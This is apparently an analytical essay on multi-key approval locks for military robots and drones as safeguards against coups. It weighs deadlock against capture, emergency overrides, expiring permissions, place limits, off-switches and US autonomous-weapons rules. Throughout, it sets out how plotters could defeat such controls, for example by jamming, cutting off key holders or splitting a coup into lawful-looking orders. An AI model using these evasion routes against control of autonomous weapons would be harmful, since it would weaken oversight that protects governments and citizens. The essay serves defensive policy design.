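Suppose a government has 10,000 robots that can be used only if four of five key holders approve, and a rebel colonel has 500 soldiers. The colonel would need four key holders to use the robots, but would only have to stop two from approving to keep the robots out of the fight. This could be done without the two holders' consent, by blocking a road, cutting a telephone line or sending a false warning to stay indoors. An undecided holder has the same effect as one who refuses, and many people are undecided in the first hours of a coup.

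Each holder is therefore much more likely to be out of reach during a coup than on an ordinary day, when the chance is 10 percent. If that chance rises to 30 percent, the chance of deadlock is 16 percent with a threshold of three and 47 percent with a threshold of four. A state that raises its threshold to prevent a coup might therefore make one easier by making deadlock more likely.

In a self-coup, whether a deadlock helps the president depends on who controls the forces outside the lock. If his guards and the police obey him, he gains from freezing the army's robots and needs only enough key holders to block authorization. If the guards and police would refuse, a freeze takes away his best means of seizing power. Keeping some human soldiers outside the scheme reduces the harm of a deadlock because they can defend the government without the key holders' approval, though they can also attack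 it.

### Ways out of a deadlock

Designers can make lawful orders easier to approve in several ways, but each way also makes some unlawful orders easier to approve. The table starts from a 4-of-5 scheme and again assumes that each person has an independent 10 percent chance of each kind of failure.

| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five must approve | 0.05% | 8.1% |
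| Two of five can approve a defensive order | 8.1% for defensive orders | 0.05% for defensive orders |
| Each holder has a deputy who can approve instead | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| One other official can override a deadlock | 10% | 0.8% |

Plotters would call their orders defensive to get the lower threshold, and a robot may be unable to tell whether they are. The state could apply the lower threshold only in places on a fixed list, and only to robots already stationed there. Plotters then couldn't use it to send the whole force to the capital, but the government couldn't use it to send reinforcements either.

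Deputies give the best figures in the table. They make deadlock about 80 times less likely, but they also make capture about 12 times more likely because plotters can approach two people for each seat. The figures overstate the benefit of deputies, because a deputy who works for the holder will often be in the same building and may well be loyal to the same party. A deputy appointed by a different institution would be more independent, but kidnapping the holder could then move the seat from one branch of government to another.

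Halting an operation should require fewer approvals than starting one, because a deceived or coerced board may have to undo its mistake quickly. Such a response can be delayed, as it was at Chainflip. An automatic warning appeared eight minutes after the first theft, but in a channel that nobody had yet connected to the emergency system. An hour passed before a staff member raised the alarm, and another 40 minutes before new keys were in place.

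If any one of five holders can halt the force, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is disloyal and willing to misuse the power. Making the halt expire after an hour unless three holders confirm it would limit the damage from one disloyal holder, but the plotters might need only an hour. A better rule might let one holder stop robots from advancing or firing first, but still let them hold their positions and defend themselves. This would still help plotters attack a building the robots had not yet reached.

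Emergency overrides are the most dangerous remedy because they restore the single key that the scheme was supposed to remove. The 10 percent in the table rests on the assumption that plotters can cause the emergency, which they usually can if an emergency means that too few holders are answering. A president who wanted sole control of the robots would only have to disconnect the other holders and wait. Sokolski warns in his preface to the collection of nuclear case studies that people with enough authority or access can override protections or find a way around them, and an override written into the rules makes this easier.

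A state that still wanted to let one official act alone could limit that power to a few actions, disclose any use immediately and have the power lapse within hours. It would need to choose the actions carefully. A colonel attempting a coup with 500 soldiers would want all robots ordered back to their bases, so even that seemingly harmless order could be dangerous.

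## Why launch locks transfer poorly to forces that operate continuously

A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life because routine operations don't require it. Drones and armed robots are used every day to patrol, carry supplies, train with soldiers and, in a war, attack. A state that wants several key holders to approve orders to these machines therefore has to choose which of thousands of ordinary orders need approval.

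### Five conditions behind the nuclear lock

Nuclear locks work under five favourable conditions, and most drones and robots do not fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Drones and armed robots |
|---|---|---|
| Use is rare | Nobody has used one in war since 1945 | An army at war may fly hundreds of missions a day |
| The weapon is normally locked | Locking it costs little in peacetime | A locked robot cannot patrol |
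| Weapons are few | Owners can track each one | Ukraine alone made more than a million drones in 2024 |
| One recognizable act matters | Launch or detonation | Moving, watching, blocking and shooting can all matter |
| No routine lawful use | Crews only move, maintain and practise with it | Most use is routine and lawful |

People notice a request more when it is rare. Those who have never received a real request for nuclear codes will stop what they are doing to find out what is happening. They would pay less attention to a drone request if it were the fortieth they had received that morning.

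Soldiers who must open a lock every day have a reason to bypass it. Strategic Air Command left the Minuteman enabling code with its launch crews until 1977, although those crews never had to fire a missile. A unit that spent ten minutes opening a lock every morning would have a much stronger motive to leave it open, and its commander might well allow it.

The more weapons a force has, the longer a theft can go unnoticed. A missing nuclear bomb is a national emergency, but an army that loses hundreds of drones a week might not notice if coup plotters stole a few dozen.

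Launch locks transfer better to large, expensive machines. A country with thirty long-range armed drones could keep them locked in hangars and require several approvals for each flight. Such controls become harder to apply as machines get cheaper and take over more of soldiers' daily work, which is also when they could best replace soldiers in a coup.

### Two hundred missions a day

Suppose an army flies 200 drone missions a day and three key holders each spend ten minutes reviewing every mission. The reviews would take 100 person-hours a day, or more than 33 hours for each holder. Key holders such as ministers and judges would hand the job to staff. Those staff would need to understand military operations and would probably come from the armed forces, so the scheme would lose much of the independence that justified it.

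The reviewers would also see about 73,000 missions a year, nearly all of them lawful, so they would come to expect the next one to be lawful too. They would be under pressure to hurry, and if they cut each review to 30 seconds, the daily total would fall to five person-hours. If, for illustration, a careful reviewer misses 5 percent of unlawful orders and a hurried one misses 80 percent, three careful reviewers working independently would all miss about one unlawful order in 8,000, while three hurried ones would all miss about half.

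Broader approvals reduce the work but give plotters more time to misuse them. The table keeps three reviews of ten minutes for each approval.

| What one approval covers | Review time per day | How long plotters could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| One mission | 100 person-hours | A few hours |
| One of 20 units for a day | 10 person-hours | Up to a day |
| The whole force for a day | 30 person-minutes | Up to a day |
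| The whole force for 30 days | 1 person-minute | Up to 30 days |

Key holders could spend a full working day on each monthly approval, which would take 24 person-hours a month instead of 3,000. But if plotters took over the headquarters the next morning, they would have valid authority for another 29 days. That is much longer than the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, which lasted three days, or the Turkish attempt of 2016, which failed overnight.

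Another way to save time is to do the careful thinking in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) addresses machines that act too fast for people to follow, and others, such as undersea surveillance craft, that act so slowly that people stop paying attention. It proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients write in case they become unable to decide about their own care. Commanders would first watch the machines in simulation, with fast systems slowed down and slow systems sped up, and then set out what the machines may do.

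Devitt writes about moral and legal responsibility in war and does not discuss coups, but key holders could use the same method by approving a list of standard missions once and reviewing only the exceptions. If 190 of the 200 daily missions were standard, reviewing the other ten would take five person-hours a day. Plotters would then try to make their orders look like standard missions, such as "guard a public building," which would almost certainly be on the list.

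### American rules approve weapons rather than orders

The United States reviews types of autonomous weapon before they enter service. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets policy for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. Three senior officials must approve a weapon it covers before formal development begins, and three must approve it before it enters service, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

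This resembles a 3-of-3 scheme with an emergency override, because the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need". Everyone involved belongs to the same department. US law requires the secretary to report any waiver to Congress's defence committees within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. That helps legislators supervise weapons purchases, but a coup could be over long before the report arrived. The directive does not require anyone outside the department to approve an order to a weapon already in service.

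The reviews may become lighter. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so it is hard to judge how strict the reviews have been.

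Officials and experts also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026) considers this gap critical in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The definition would matter for a lock too. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note that a loitering munition, a drone that finds a target and crashes into it, may switch between attacks that a person authorizes and attacks that its AI carries out. If only autonomous attacks needed approval, plotters could claim that a person was in control, so the lock would have to apply to the machine in every mode.

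Such weapons are already in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list deployed military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities from seven countries. One is Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly has autonomous targeting.

The Pentagon plans to combine its scattered drone efforts in an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command's approved mission is mostly to build and sustain unmanned forces, so its commander may never direct them in operations. Still, a single headquarters with influence over every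 service's drones would make approval rules easier to introduce and just as easy to remove.

Congress could demand such rules in return for passing the law that a new combatant command requires. But its leverage may be limited, because the memo Vincent obtained says the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to work on new rules for autonomous weapons within two years. They left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and all 128 members have to agree. The convention applies to armed conflict and not to riots or similar disturbances, so even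 binding rules might not cover a quick coup.

Laws written for soldiers can fail to cover machines. Patell and Guest examine a 2014 bill on war powers that defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. A strike by machines might involve no members of the armed forces and be over in an hour. Congress never passed the bill, but a law on domestic deployments that copied its wording would not cover robots.

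### A coup made of lawful orders

Imagine a president who expects to lose a vote in parliament on Friday and sends five orders to a robot force:

1. On Monday, 300 robots move from a border base to the capital for a security exercise.
2. On Tuesday, after an anonymous threat, they begin guarding parliament.
3. On Wednesday they close four nearby roads to keep out car bombs.
4. On Thursday, drones watch a demonstration to protect the marchers.
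5. On Friday the robots admit only people on an approved list to the building.

Governments give orders like these for good reasons, but together the orders let the president decide who can vote. Only the last one is plainly suspicious. If the key holders refuse it, the robots will still be at the doors and on the roads, under permissions the key holders have already signed.

In a 3-of-5 scheme, if three holders were picked at random to handle each order in a sequence of five, there would be about a 64 percent chance that no holder had seen the whole sequence.

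Davidson and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI models that help people plan a coup. A single request may look just like legal work, and the misuse may become apparent only over many sessions. They recommend keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns, taking each user's role into account. They concede that later review is of little help when a single bad response can be catastrophic, as it can be in the armed forces. A review every evening might work against the president in the example, but a faster plotter could send all five orders in an afternoon, before the review took place.

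A limit on how many machines can be in an area would be harder to evade than a check on each order. For example, the rule might allow no more than 50 armed robots within five kilometres of parliament unless both the executive and the legislature approve, however many orders brought them there. Both branches would also need a map of where the force was. Plotters could still keep 300 robots six kilometres away, and at 30 kilometres an hour the robots would reach parliament in 12 minutes.

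None of the five orders involves firing a weapon. A permissive action link blocks the arming circuit because detonation is by far the greatest danger a nuclear bomb poses. A robot with a locked gun could still stand in a doorway, block a bridge or follow an opposition leader home. The police could use camera drones to see where protesters were gathering. The sight of robots around parliament could also persuade undecided officers that the president had already won. A lock that prevented all this would have to cover movement and surveillance too, and the army uses the machines for both every day.

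### Permission that lapses

If authorizations expire, plotters who seize a headquarters lose control of the force unless the key holders renew its authorization. How short an authorization can be depends on how long the robots may be out of contact. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links to each other's drones. Engineers have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and with software that can finish an attack after the link fails.

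If the key holders renew the permission every six hours and the robots must keep operating through 12 hours of jamming, each permission has to last 18 hours, because the jamming might begin just before a renewal. Plotters who cut off the key holders would then have between 12 and 18 hours before the permission expired, enough time for an overnight coup. Any permission that lets the force operate through enemy jamming also lets it operate for just as long after its own key holders refuse to renew.

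The state could use different periods in different places. Robots at the border might have 18 hours, while those in the capital, where the government can connect guard posts by buried cable, might have one hour. But anyone who controlled the cable could then disarm the capital's defenders in an hour. The KGB's control of Gorbachev's telephones shows that the danger is realistic.

Designers must also decide what a robot does when its permission lapses. If it stops where it is, it may go on blocking the road to parliament. If it drives back to base, an enemy who jams communications at the front for long enough can make the defenders leave. An enemy planning a surprise attack could also time it for just before permissions expire.

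### Limits on place

A robot can check a geographic limit more easily than most rules, but it needs an accurate position to do so, and armies jam satellite navigation as well as radio. If the robot stops when it loses its position, an enemy can halt it with a jammer. If it keeps going, plotters can jam it themselves and drive it to the capital.

A robot can also estimate its position from its own movements. If the error is 1 percent of the distance travelled, a robot that has driven 200 kilometres from the border will be off by about two kilometres. That is accurate enough to keep it away from a distant capital, but not to keep it off a particular street.

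The main drawback is delay in a surprise attack. On the first day of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian troops landed by helicopter at an airport just outside Kyiv. If a rule had kept armed robots away from the capital, enough key holders would have had to lift it during missile strikes before the robots could join that battle.

A complete ban on domestic use would be an even greater handicap for a country that expects to fight on its own soil. Davidson and colleagues' narrower rule, against using autonomous weapons on citizens, avoids that problem but is hard for a machine to apply.

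Banning machines by type may be more practical. Interceptors that shoot down missiles and drones could still operate at home because they cannot hold a road or search a building, although plotters might use one against the president's aircraft. Ground robots would need special approval. The ban would also have to cover police and private robots, since Davidson and colleagues argue that similar safeguards should apply to any general-purpose machine that someone could quickly turn into a weapon.

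Bans on domestic use also assume that the country keeps enough human soldiers to deal with an insurrection. If it does, a plotter still has to persuade people to cooperate. If it has replaced most of its soldiers with machines to save money, a ban will leave a small force of machines loyal to the plotter, or a small unit of disloyal soldiers, with hardly any opposition.

### Ammunition under separate guard

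Storing ammunition apart from the robots has a great advantage over any electronic rule because jamming does not affect it. Plotters would need to win over or overpower another group of people, as they would at a Pakistani warhead store.

Ammunition is much easier to replace than a nuclear core. Robots that fire ordinary rifle rounds can use what soldiers carry, and troops in Ukraine have attached grenades to hobby drones. A loitering munition combines drone and warhead in one weapon, so the army would need a design with a detachable warhead. Even without ammunition, 300 robots could surround parliament, and nobody on the street could tell whether they were loaded.

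Loading also takes time. If a two-person team needs five minutes for each robot, ten teams would take two and a half hours to load 300. That delay is acceptable in a quiet garrison but dangerous near a hostile border, so robots at the front would probably be kept loaded. A plotter would look for a reason to bring those robots to the capital. The ammunition guards could also help a coup by refusing to open the store while the government's own robots were trying to defend it.

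### Why an off-switch is not a lock

When no signal arrives, an off-switch leaves a weapon running, whereas an enabling lock keeps it disabled.

| | Enabling lock | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| If no signal arrives | The weapon stays off | The weapon keeps working |
| What jamming does | Keeps loyal robots idle | Protects rebel robots from shutdown |
| What a stolen key allows | Using the force | Disarming the force |
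| Nuclear counterpart | Permissive action link | Command disablement |

The lock therefore protects better against an unauthorized start, while the off-switch is more useful in a surprise attack, when robots must act before anyone can approve. The off-switch fails if a rebel unit can jam the signal or remove the antenna. Engineers could make the robot stop whenever it lost the signal, but that would turn the off-switch into an expiring authorization, and an enemy could then stop the robot by jamming the signal.

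Davidson and colleagues recommend a hard-wired off-switch, but in one of their scenarios a president hacks the army's machines, shuts some down and uses the rest to impose martial law. An off-switch for the whole force would let him shut machines down without hacking them. A separate switch for each unit would reduce this danger but slow the response if every unit rebelled at once.

Who should hold the switches depends on whether the state has other forces. Giving a court or legislature the power to stop all the robots would be fairly safe if human soldiers can defend the government, but much more dangerous if the robots are its only defence.

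### Small units under separate officers

Small groups of machines under separate officers cope best with wartime conditions. An officer near the machines can use a short-range radio or a cable, which is harder to jam than a link to the capital, and can respond to a surprise attack without waiting for key holders.

Continuous supervision takes many people, and armies buy autonomous machines partly to need fewer. A force of 10,000 robots, with one officer for every 50, requires 200 officers on duty, or 600 in total if they work eight-hour shifts. A budget office might ask whether one officer could supervise 500 robots, which would cut the number on duty to 20. A plotter who wanted 1,000 robots would then have to recruit two officers instead of 20. The safeguard would be weaker even though nobody had removed it, and each increase in group size would look like good management.

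Two hundred separate commands would slow down machines that fight as a single swarm, and an enemy with a faster, centrally controlled swarm might win. Pressure from rivals would probably push armies towards larger groups just when these safeguards mattered most.

### What even a coarse approval does

Defenders of multi-party approval can answer that it does not need to catch everything. Without it, a general who commands the robots can send them to parliament on his own authority. If moving more than 50 armed robots into the capital requires approval from three of five key holders, he must win over or deceive three people, any of whom might report him.

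Davidson and colleagues suggest that many potential plotters are opportunists who would seriously consider seizing power only if they found they could do it easily. A safeguard might therefore stop a less determined president from trying, even if a determined one could eventually remove it.

This answer is convincing for approvals tied to a particular step, but not for a general permission. Once the holders have signed a 30-day authorization, the general needs nobody else's consent until it expires. Their signatures may even help him, because police and soldiers deciding whom to obey would see that a judge and two legislators had approved the force's orders.

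The approvals are therefore best kept for a few acts that are rare and easy to recognize, such as bringing a large armed force into the capital, issuing live ammunition there, or putting many separate units under one commander. If an army needed four such approvals a month, three holders could spend an hour on each, a total of 12 person-hours. Refusal would usually do the army little harm, except during a real attack on the capital, when the government would have to reach three of the five holders within minutes.
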